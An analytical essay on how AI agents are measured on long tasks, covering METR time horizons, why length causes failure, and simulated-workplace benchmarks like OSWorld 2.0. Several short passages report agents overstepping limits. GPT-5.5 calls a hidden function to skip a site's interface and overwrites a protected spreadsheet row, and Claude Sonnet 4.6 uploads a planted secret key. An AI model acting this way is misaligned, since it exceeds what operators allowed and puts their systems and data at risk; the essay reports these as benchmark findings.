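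The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chance of completing a particular one can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found a similar pattern in METR's data for 26 models. For 83% of the pairings of a model with a task, the repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed. The fitted curves would have predicted about 60% if the attempts were independent. Human time evidently leaves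 out much of what makes a particular task hard for a particular agent, and running the agent again after it fails will often not help.

### When the long tasks run out

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026, the second kind had become scarce. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set has only 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimates would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

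The estimate is 2.3 times the interval's lower end, but the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. The upper end is so far away because only failures on very long tasks can show that the horizon is not very long, and there were few such tasks. There is plenty of evidence against a very short horizon from tasks that people finish in an hour or two. A curve that crosses 50% success at 12 hours and one that crosses it at 50 hours can fit the same results almost equally well.

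METR had already tried to fix this by expanding its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increasing the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Models then improved enough to widen the interval again, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable.

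The expansion also changed the estimates. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. The doubling time of the best horizon, measured from 2023 onward, fell from 165 days to 131. A time horizon therefore depends on both the model and the set of tasks, although measuring it in hours of human work makes it look like a property of the model alone.

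METR published its next set of results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks with far longer estimated human times and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

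A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year. METR first reported a doubling every seven months for 2019 to 2025, which is a little over threefold in a year. Even at the faster pace, the interval for Opus 4.6 extends from about 4 months of progress below the estimate to about 9 months above it.

The longer tasks address that problem, but Faisal adds that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates. More long tasks can narrow the statistical interval, but METR has calculated its intervals by resampling tasks and runs, which treats the human times as exact. If its experts overestimated the time for every long task by a factor of two, the horizons of the best models would be about twice as long as they should be, and the intervals would not reflect the error.

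### Whose working time?

Estimates were also common before November. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the 228 tasks had an expert's estimate instead of a usable measurement. Measurements were scarcest for the longest tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times.

The measured times also have problems. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR recruited its contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks, had about three successful attempts per task in the original study, and paid by the hour, with bonuses for speed. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. On some problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. If that ratio held for long tasks, a task that took contractors 40 hours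 would take someone who knew the code about two to eight hours.

METR accepts that its task times are probably longer than people who know the work would need. It recommends reading a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. This definition is reasonable, and it may be the right one for a company deciding whether to hire a freelancer. It is less useful for deciding whether to replace an experienced employee, who may get much more done in two hours.

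METR also replies that if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon shrinks by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin answers that the errors are unlikely to be uniform. Experts may save a larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones, and public solutions to some tasks may have raised success rates unevenly. The first possibility would lengthen the doubling time. For example, if the true time grows only as the 0.8 power of the measured time, a task with twice the measured length is really about 1.74 times as long, and a doubling time of four months would become five.

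*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested part of this dispute by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The analysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger contractors to the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

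The evidence favours METR on the trend, though not conclusively, and Witkin on the level. The level matters more for judging what share of a job an agent can do, because an employer cannot work out from a steady doubling time whether today's agent can handle an eight-hour assignment or only a three-hour one.

### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks are also neater than most paid work. Its researchers rated them on 16 sources of "messiness", such as an environment that changes on its own or the risk that a single mistake ruins the result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. Witkin notes that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and would have made that the main result. Models have improved greatly since then, but the objection still applies to how people interpret the time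 horizon, because real assignments often have vague goals and no automatic scorer.

Results from other benchmarks suggest that the kind of task matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours, although METR had estimated the earlier Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The two tests also differ in harness and scoring. Still, if an hour of human work were equally difficult for agents in both, a much higher completion rate would be expected.

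METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, often with less robust data. Horizons in these areas also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a figure in hours needs to be reported with the kind of work it covers.

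### Why equal multiples are not equal steps

The logistic formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 therefore looks the same on METR's chart as progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, a tenfold increase in both cases. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 models.

They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the same set of answers. They replaced log₂ *t* with a flexible curve, *f*(log₂ *t*), which could bend to fit the data but had to be the same for all models. Difficulty rose almost steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes.

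If 3-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for agents, a model that completes half of the 3-minute tasks will complete nearly half of the 30-minute ones. A slight improvement can then raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain in ability. The flexible curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did, on all 12 scores that Nguyen and Fithian used, so the flat stretch is probably not an artifact of the fitting.

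The correction matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the straight line and the flexible curve nearly coincide, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also found that their ability estimates, put on a suitable scale, match METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how much models have improved, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

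This is less reassuring for tasks of several days or weeks, because difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond the 228 tasks, the longest of which took about 30 hours. A straight-line fit could not reveal another range of lengths where difficulty barely rises, which would let horizons grow sharply with little gain in ability, or one where it rises steeply, which would make real gains look small.

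One reason to expect such a change, according to Cotra, is that longer tasks are easier to divide among several people. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide, because each action depends on the ones before it. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If the pieces were fully separable, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the parts. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has suggested measuring very long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, which would discount the work that people can do in parallel.

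## Whether length itself makes agents fail

Agents complete a smaller share of long tasks than of short ones, but long tasks also tend to be harder. Agents fail a far larger share of the workflows in *OSWorld 2.0* than of the two-minute tasks in its first version, but *OSWorld 2.0* also chose its workflows for their complexity. A four-hour job is more likely than a four-minute one to contain a step that the agent couldn't do even as a separate task. Splitting a long job into short tasks might help a great deal if its length causes the failure, but it won't help if such a step does.

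Telling the two apart requires giving the same agent the same work in a short setting and a long one, with the same information, the same scoring and enough tool calls to finish. Each of the main experiments holds only some of these fixed.

### The simplest model

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failed step ruins the result. The whole task then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, this is about 37%. In this model, longer tasks fail more often only because they have more chances to fail, since no step is harder than it would be alone.

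Small improvements in per-step accuracy, *p*, greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. An agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, which is 69 steps when *p* is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that progress can seem to slow on short tests while the length of task that models can complete is still growing fast.

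*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* applies the same idea to METR's results, with minutes of human work instead of steps. If an agent has a constant risk of failure per minute, its 50% horizon is its half-life, and its 80% horizon should be about a third as long. This predicts an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, somewhat more than the 15 minutes METR measured.

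Real tasks violate the model's assumptions, which can make its predictions too high or too low. Each example in the table has 100 steps and a measured per-step success rate of 99%, so *p*ⁿ predicts a 37% success rate for the whole task.

| Assumption | Example in which it fails | True chance of success | Prediction of 37% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on different steps are independent | Steps always succeed in half of the tasks and succeed 98% of the time in the rest | 57% | too low |
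| The steps of a task are equally difficult | 99 steps succeed 99.5% of the time, and one succeeds 50% of the time | 30% | too high |
| Errors are final | The agent repairs half of its errors | 61% | too low |
| Steps are no harder in long tasks | Step success is 99% in short tasks but 98% in this one | 13% | too high |

Software building gives a rough check on whether failures are independent. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) tests agents on building 17 web products through 241 feature requests. Products have 32 test plans on average, and a product passes only if all its plans pass. The three strongest models pass up to 98% of the plans. If failures were independent, about 52% of builds would fully work (0.98³²), but the best result is 65%. The 98% and 65% figures may come from different models, but a result above the prediction would be expected if failures cluster in the same builds.

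### Why a success curve is not enough

Ord, who proposed the half-life model, concluded in 2026 that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot support this conclusion.

Suppose an agent has a 10% risk of failure per minute on half of all tasks and a 1% risk on the other half. It would complete 63% of 10-minute tasks, 47% of 20-minute tasks and 39% of 30-minute tasks. The risk within each task is constant, but the curve flattens as if the agent became more reliable the longer it worked. This happens because the agent fails nearly all the long high-risk tasks, so its successes on long tasks come mostly from the low-risk ones. Zhao proves that the curve can flatten even if the risk rises during every task. To find out what happens within a task, researchers need to observe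 the same steps in tasks of different lengths.

### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao ran this test with chains of small calculations. At each step, the model multiplies the last result by one number and adds another, taking both from lists in the prompt. The first half of each 48-step chain is identical to a 24-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when the task continued to step 48, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. Further runs with this model on new chains gave drops of 9.5 to 14 points. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell 31.5 points when the task grew to 96 steps.

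Later steps were also more likely to fail, so the *p*ⁿ model greatly overestimates the share of runs with every step right here. If the second half of each 48-step chain had been as reliable as the first, that share would have been 49.5 percentage points higher.

On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists in the prompt caused the largest part of the accuracy loss, though they added only 144 tokens. Having to produce more answers had a smaller effect. Accuracy also fell in a version where no step used an earlier result, so the loss doesn't require a chain of dependent steps. The experiment is well controlled, but it covers only two modest models doing arithmetic without tools. It shows that length can make identical steps harder, but not how much this affects a leading agent on real work.

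*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) comes closer to real work, with 32 everyday projects collected from people of varied backgrounds and set in a simulated world with 70 web applications. Later stages of a project depend on earlier decisions, calculated values and files, and a run can take thousands of steps. The strongest model completes 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one, but no combination of model and harness finishes a project.

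That no agent finished a project is weak evidence that length itself makes agents fail. If a project had five subtasks, each with an independent 38.5% chance of success, an agent would finish fewer than 1 project in 100. Better evidence comes from the subtasks that agents attempted both alone and within complete projects. Agents did substantially worse on these within projects, under identical scoring criteria, so the difficulty of the subtasks cannot explain the difference.

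In a project, an agent reaches a subtask with a long record of earlier work and has to use whatever it produced, such as a budget with a wrong total. An isolated subtask presumably starts from correct materials. The performance gap between the two settings is good evidence that agents perform worse in long projects, but it may reflect both poor use of the record and errors carried over from earlier stages.

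### More work of the same kind

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) builds larger tasks by adding more work of the same kind. Its 1,050 tasks belong to seven simulated businesses, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. A generator links standard procedures into a task, so that a freight movement, for instance, needs the manifest from the previous one. A rule-based program first solves each task to prove that it is possible. The task's workload is the number of tokens this program exchanges with its tools, from 64,000 to a million tokens. Agents may make as many tool calls as the program did, plus one more for every two business operations it performed.

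The table compares the smallest and largest workloads. The last column treats a million-token task as sixteen 64,000-token tasks that must all succeed, so for Grok 4.6 it is 0.9¹⁶.

| Model | Goals met, 64K | Goals met, 1M | Tasks completed, 64K | Tasks completed, 1M | *p*ⁿ prediction for 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 73.4% | 90.0% | 52.4% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 22.9% | 5.0% |
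| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 26.2% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 21.3% | 78.6% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 34.1% | 51.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

All five models complete more of the largest tasks than *p*ⁿ predicts. The ratio of sixteen is nominal, because each workload level covers a range. Even with a ratio of eight, the lowest possible, the predictions for Grok, DeepSeek and GPT would be too low. Differences between tasks probably explain much of the gap. Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen each complete more than half of the largest tasks in social campaigns and in documentation, while no model completes any in research or manufacturing.

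The share of individual goals met falls for all five models as tasks include more goals, whereas it should stay constant if goals are independent and equally difficult. Some of the fall comes from the links between goals, since an agent cannot book a connection that depends on a missing manifest. SkillHorizon increases the amount of work and the need for coordination together, so its results cannot isolate the effect of length.

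### The same request with more to read

*You don't need long context* (2026) groups its benchmarks by whether the context becomes long because the agent's own record grows or because the source material is long to begin with. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) varies the source material in 15 tasks adapted from Toolathlon. It keeps each request the same while increasing the information in the environment from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. In one task, the agent collects exam dates from a course website and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. The larger versions have more courses, announcements and messages.

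Every model did worse as the environment grew. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of tasks at 8,000 tokens, 34.0% at 128,000 and 14.7% at 256,000. GPT-5.2 fell from 72.0% to 38.7% and then to 21.3%, and Kimi K2 Thinking from 74.7% to 8.0% and then to 2.7%.

Some of these losses occurred because the harness cut off the oldest text once a run exceeded Claude's 200,000-token context window. But an agent can evidently fail well before its context is full. Gemini 3 Flash had a window of over a million tokens, yet it fell from 64.0% to 21.3% at 128,000 tokens, where its runs averaged only 101,000.

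Giving an agent more to read can also increase the number of operations it must perform, even when the wording of the request stays the same. For example, a student with more courses has more exams to enter, and one missing exam fails the whole task.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLongBench*, avoided this problem by having models answer questions about finished records. The records come from a guessing game in which a player searches for a hidden Pokémon character, using a search tool and feedback on each guess. In one format the tool returns short lists, and the record has hundreds of turns. In the other it returns long lists, and the record has fewer turns but a similar total length. GPT-4.1 had these results on records of 128,000 tokens:

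| Record | Question about | Text needed for an answer (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few long turns | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Many short turns | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Many short turns | Search results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Few long turns | Search results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy ranges from 25% to 68% at the same total length, so context length alone is a poor predictor of accuracy. The model did worse the more text it had to go through to assemble an answer. But the questions differ in kind, and four averages from one model can't prove that the amount of text is the cause.

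### Poor reading, spreading errors and early stopping

These experiments suggest three ways length could cause failure: the model uses a long context poorly, early errors spread to later steps, or the agent stops before it has finished and checked the work. Each needs a different remedy, but most of the experiments are consistent with more than one of these causes.

AgentLongBench is the best evidence that models use context poorly, because the models it tests have no earlier mistakes of their own to build on and no long job to abandon. Zhao's result with the longer lists also supports this explanation. In LOCA-bench, one agent correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

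But agents also fail in long projects for reasons other than poor reading. In *Take It From Here*, Chen (2026) had agents take over software projects from a long history of requests. Across six combinations of model and harness and 37 requested changes, agents fully delivered 4.95% of the changes. They delivered 8.11% when Chen gave them a correct statement of the requirements instead of leaving them to work it out from the history. If each combination attempted every change once, these rates amount to 11 and 18 successes out of 222. Because agents still failed at most changes when given the correct requirements, most of the difficulty evidently lay in making the changes.

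Sinha and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on how errors spread. They supplied the plan and the necessary knowledge, so a model only had to carry out the steps. Models made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier mistakes. This effect persisted in larger models but shrank when models reasoned before answering. An error can therefore make later steps less reliable, even those that don't use its result.

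Studies of failed runs also show errors persisting. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failures by teams of agents and traced the typical failure to an error about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but in most of these no agent acted on it. This is weaker evidence about length than it may appear, because a language model annotated the runs, it was told to find the earliest fault that led to the failure, and half the runs in the largest group had nine steps or fewer.

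SkillHorizon directly compares workloads of different sizes. When a goal failed a check, agents met it within the next seven checks 87.9% of the time at 64,000 tokens and 73.0% at a million. Agents also failed more often at final assembly as workloads grew. Among runs that met at least 90% of their goals, the whole task succeeded 95.3% of the time at the smallest workload and 71.6% at the largest.

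Early stopping is the most visible failure in the largest tasks. Liu and colleagues examined failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer. In 2.4% of these runs at 64,000 tokens and 54.0% at a million, the agent had met less than a quarter of its goals and still had more than half of its tool calls left, so a tight budget can't explain these failures.

Agents in LOCA-bench also explored too little. One agent, which had to find every product in a shop that met certain criteria, retrieved the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no match and stopped. For most models, the number of tool calls levelled off once the environment reached 96,000 tokens, even though larger environments contained more to read.

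A long context may lead an agent to conclude wrongly that it has seen everything and stop early, so early stopping and poor reading can be the same failure. A useful experiment would be to return an early submission to the agent with a reminder that work remains. If the agent then finished the work correctly, stopping early would be the main problem, but if it continued and made mistakes, it would have a different weakness.

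### Clearing and summarising old context

If a long context is harmful, removing old material from it should help. Zeng and colleagues tested several ways to do this at 128,000 tokens, along with other changes to how agents manage information. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Change | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Delete old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
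| Delete old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Replace the history with a summary | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Report how much context remains | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Let the model keep notes in files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Let the model call tools from a program | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Each figure comes from 75 tasks, so one task is worth 1.3 percentage points. When old material was deleted or summarised, agents completed between two fewer and five more tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The test was also weak for Gemini and GPT-5.2, because deletion and summarising began only when the context passed 200,000 tokens. Their unmodified runs averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens respectively, so many runs probably never reached that point.

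Calling tools from a program helped all three models complete seven to ten more tasks each. The program can go through every page of a product list and return only the matches. This keeps intermediate results out of the context and prevents the agent from stopping after the first page, so the gain doesn't show which effect mattered more.

Fang and colleagues added four retrieval or memory systems to one model on AgentLongBench. The model did better without them at most lengths. The researchers suggest that summaries and searches lose constraints needed to solve the puzzle.

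In SkillHorizon, the harness summarised the history when the context reached about 200,000 tokens. Runs with at least one summary met 71.3% of their goals, compared with 37.0% for runs without one in the same environments and with the same workloads and models. Liu and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that summaries help, because an agent that stops early never reaches the point where one is made. Runs with summaries averaged 1,159 tool calls, compared with 303 for the others.

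A narrower comparison looks only at steps that needed an earlier output. The work passed its first check 84.5% of the time when that output was still in the context word for word, and 77.2% of the time when a summary had replaced it. After further attempts the gap shrank to about two points, but agents with the summary needed twice as many extra checks. They could retrieve the earlier output with their tools, so losing it from the context usually led to more work and only occasionally to missing the goal.

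## Simulated workplaces and how their state is checked

HandsOffBench tests the same subtask alone and inside a longer project, which is possible only because researchers control everything around the agent. They can't reset a real office to the same starting state for each agent, so designers build simulated workplaces. Scores from a simulated workplace are informative about real work only if the simulation causes much the same difficulties.

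### What a simulated office needs

If the task is to file an expense claim, every agent has to start with the same inbox, bank account and claims system, or a later agent might find the claim already filed. The software must restore this starting state before each run and keep simultaneous runs apart, so that one agent's emails don't turn up in another's inbox. The data must be believable, which mostly means that the records agree with one another. For example, a hotel receipt needs a bank charge for the same amount. The services must be stateful, meaning that they keep the agent's changes, so a draft saved at step 50 is still there at step 400. Finally, the grader must be able to read the result.

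The starting data also affect how hard a task is. In the Toolathlon paper, Li and colleagues point out that a folder with one useful file is easier to work with than one with ten mixed files, even if the request is nearly identical. They prepared starting data for 72 of their 108 tasks, including a university course with dozens of students.

### Live websites and local copies

Live websites are realistic and don't have to be built, but they change. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong research group that made both versions of OSWorld, had this problem with the first version. Its researchers checked the tasks in four rounds before the release in April 2024 and spent hundreds more hours on maintenance, yet several institutions still reported about 300 problems. Some websites blocked agents as robots or showed them CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to keep programs out. An agent could therefore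 score lower because a shopping site had changed, even if the agent was no weaker.

Live services are also hard to fill and reset. To create a realistic Gmail inbox with hundreds of emails from different senders, every team that ran Toolathlon would have to register hundreds of Google accounts and restore the inbox before each run. Li and colleagues therefore ran open-source programs on their own machines for email, course administration and online shops, but kept live services such as Google Calendar, Notion and Snowflake. Each task took a graduate student four to six hours to build, and each round of checking took about five more hours per task. For 108 tasks, that is roughly 430 to 650 hours of building and 540 hours per round of checks.

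A local copy can be a real program or an imitation. Toolathlon's course software is Canvas, which universities use, so it has the real program's menus, limits and oddities. *OSWorld 2.0* imitates most of its websites, and *Continual Learning Exam* uses 19 mock applications with 1,024 functions that an agent can call. An imitation is easier to reset and inspect, but it has only the features and faults its designers thought to include.

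### Checking what the agent leaves behind

In one Toolathlon task, the agent must find homework submissions in an inbox, run each student's program and enter a grade in Canvas, 10 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. If a student submitted twice, the later version counts. When the agent stops, a script reads the grades in Canvas and compares them with the correct ones. Agents that enter the same grades get the same result, whether they open each email individually or write a program to process them all.

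In state-based checking, the grader compares the final databases, files and messages with what the task requires, whatever path the agent took. This avoids penalising unexpected but valid methods and doesn't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. The correct state can be determined at grading time, as when Toolathlon's scripts look up current facts such as NVIDIA's shareholders.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result when Li and colleagues published in October 2025, completing an average of 38.6% of the tasks over three runs. It completed 51.9% of them in at least one run and 20.4% in all three. LLM Stats, which tracks published scores, has since listed 59.9% for Claude Opus 4.8.

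State checks miss whatever their designers didn't think to check. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload the code. The model received full marks, although the uploaded code contained a secret access key that the designers had planted. A separate safety check caught the key but didn't affect the score. A check on the final state alone can also miss a premature decision that turned out to be right.

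### How OSWorld 2.0 is built

*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, has 108 workflows that run on a real desktop with programs for office work, design, video editing and engineering. It also includes 31 self-hosted websites, among them an imitation of Gmail called MailHub and a bank called VaultBank. The designers changed the names partly so that an agent wouldn't stray to the real Gmail after closing a tab. Trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks after learning each field from tutorials, manuals and the software itself.

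Each website keeps its data in a structured text file. Before a run, the set-up program loads the starting data. The agent is meant to use the site through a browser, as a person would, and afterwards the grader reads the final data and any uploaded files. A label in the browser identifies each agent, so several agents can use the same site without seeing each other's changes.

The grader applies an average of about 27 weighted checkpoints per task, in no fixed order. Scripts do most of the checking. Model judges determine 11.5% of the total score, on questions such as whether an email suits its context.

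The median human time of 1.6 hours is less precise than it looks, because it is based on estimates by two annotators per task, who gave ranges such as "2–5 hours".

### An expense claim in 493 steps

One task asks the agent to claim the costs of a trip to an AI conference and a talk at Stanford. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a run across five applications:

1. In the first nine steps, the agent reads the reimbursement rules, which give an account code for each type of expense. Conference airfare, for instance, is 10120.
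2. It turns to MailHub for the receipts. One for four nights in Menlo Park lists $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 in service fees and $247.38 in taxes, and the agent needs the total, $2,353.99.
3. At step 139, it opens an earlier claim to find the traveller's employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else.
4. At step 249, it filters the bank charges and finds two flights and two places to stay, which it checks against the receipts.
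5. At step 274, it runs a program that assembles screenshots of the evidence into three documents.
6. It fills in five expense lines, attaches the documents, chooses an approver and submits the claim at step 492.

The agent scored 0.76. It made mistakes about the location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. A finance office would probably return such a claim, and the run doesn't count as complete.

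The example tests dependent steps well because the form requires details found hundreds of steps earlier in different programs. Unlike in most benchmarks, a new email can arrive and change the claim while the agent is working, and a simulated user can answer questions about inconsistent evidence.

### Quality control

Small faults are easy to miss in a workflow this long, so the designers checked each task in several ways. A coding agent wrote tests for the scoring scripts. Two people then completed the task independently and checked that the instructions were sufficient and the checkpoints covered the main work. Next, several strong agents attempted it, which exposed unexpected solutions and gaps in the scoring. The team revised tasks after disagreements and removed those that stayed ambiguous or impossible.

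They also audited the scoring for two opposite errors. A script could give credit for incorrect work. For example, if the task asked for the shortest walking route but the script checked only the stops, a driving route would pass. A script could also deny credit for correct work because of a harmless difference in format.

Some checking errors remained. In a visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the applicant's savings certificate showed $12,000 instead of the required $18,000, asked for a new one, and submitted the application. It still lost marks because the checking script did not treat equivalent values as equal.

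An analysis of runs by four models suggests that such problems could be common. GPT-5.5 labeled between 31% and 43% of each model's runs as having a possible mismatch between what the agent had done and what the environment or scoring recorded, and people verified the labels. The label also covers expired sessions and unexpected resets, and the agent would not necessarily have succeeded without these problems. Even so, the completion rates probably understate what the agents could do, by an unknown amount.

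Checking by state also gives full credit for routes the designer didn't intend. In a hotel-booking task, GPT-5.5 struggled with a moving advertisement, searched the website's code and called a hidden function that opened the checkout page. The function's address included the task's number, which no real booking site would have. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in 72 of their 216 runs. Many of these workarounds would also be possible on an ordinary computer, but an employer might not permit them.

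### Results in June 2026

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest completion rate at release, 20.6%. Its partial score, the average weighted share of checkpoints met, was 54.8%. GPT-5.5 had a completion rate of 13.0% and a partial score of 49.5%, while MiniMax M3 had a completion rate of 4.6% and a partial score of 22.3%.

The average cost per task ranged from about $2.40 for MiniMax M3 to $76 for Opus 4.8 when it made one tool call at a time. Opus 4.8 did best when it made several calls per step, which cost about $72 per task. Dividing that cost by its completion rate gives about $350 per finished workflow, compared with about $196 for GPT-5.5 and $52 for MiniMax M3. A buyer would also have to pay someone to check which workflows were finished.

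Completion fell as tasks grew longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, about 5% of those between 137 and 163 minutes, and none of the longer ones. That zero comes from only 17 tasks and four models, which did not include Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.7 had kept its overall rate of 13.9% on those 17 tasks, it would have had about an 8% chance of completing none. The decline across all the groups is better evidence than the zero, though the longer tasks may also have been harder for other reasons.

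The models spent under 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them. *OSWorld 2.0* sees this as a clear opportunity for improvement, which is plausible because many runs ended almost right. But an agent can repair only the errors it notices, so more effort on repairs might not help by itself.

### Later scores

June's results are easy to mistake for current ones. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted on September 3 that the official leaderboard had not changed since June 25, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its figures from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Steel.dev collects newer results, and by late November they were much higher:

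| System | Partial score | Full completion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release; Anthropic modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular's run |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | August release, offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | August release, offline tasks only; best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark |
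| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | August release; Meta's harness |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | June release; run by the benchmark's designers |

Test conditions matter when comparing scores. The designers freeze the tasks, websites and code of each release, put corrections in a new one, and advise comparing scores only within a release. Several developers also changed the harness or left out tasks.

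Repeated results for the same model suggest that these differences don't explain most of the rise. Claude Opus 5 scored 68.3% in Snorkel's run, 70.6% in Anthropic's and 70.2% in a run on the offline tasks, all far above Opus 4.8's 54.8%. Fable 5.1's 41.7% is harder to compare with the others because Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading.

Costs have fallen as well. Simular Sai, an agent that combines language models with other software, costs $15.70 per task, or about $56 per finished workflow.

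### When the workplace changes

In another *OSWorld 2.0* task, an accountant's agent fills in a purchase-order form under rules that a manager has posted in a chat channel. While the agent is reading a request, the manager allows an exception for a camera, and later raises the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice these messages and correct the earlier entries that are now wrong. Opus 4.7 kept the form intact but missed an approval that arrived late. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row.

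*ClawMark* (2026) makes such changes part of every task. Its 100 tasks each cover two to six simulated workdays in an environment with an email server, a calendar, files, a spreadsheet and a knowledge base. At the start of each day, the agent receives a message that may announce some changes. The agent discovers unannounced changes only if it checks the environment again.

In the longest published example, the agent spends six days assessing a fire-damage claim for ¥1.2 million. One morning, a warehouse sensor log and an access log entry have appeared, and someone has replaced the table of rates, all without notice. One of the 22 checks fails if the agent approves or rejects the claim before the fire department's final report arrives. The scripts inspect the services after each day, so they can catch a premature decision that a check on the last day might miss.

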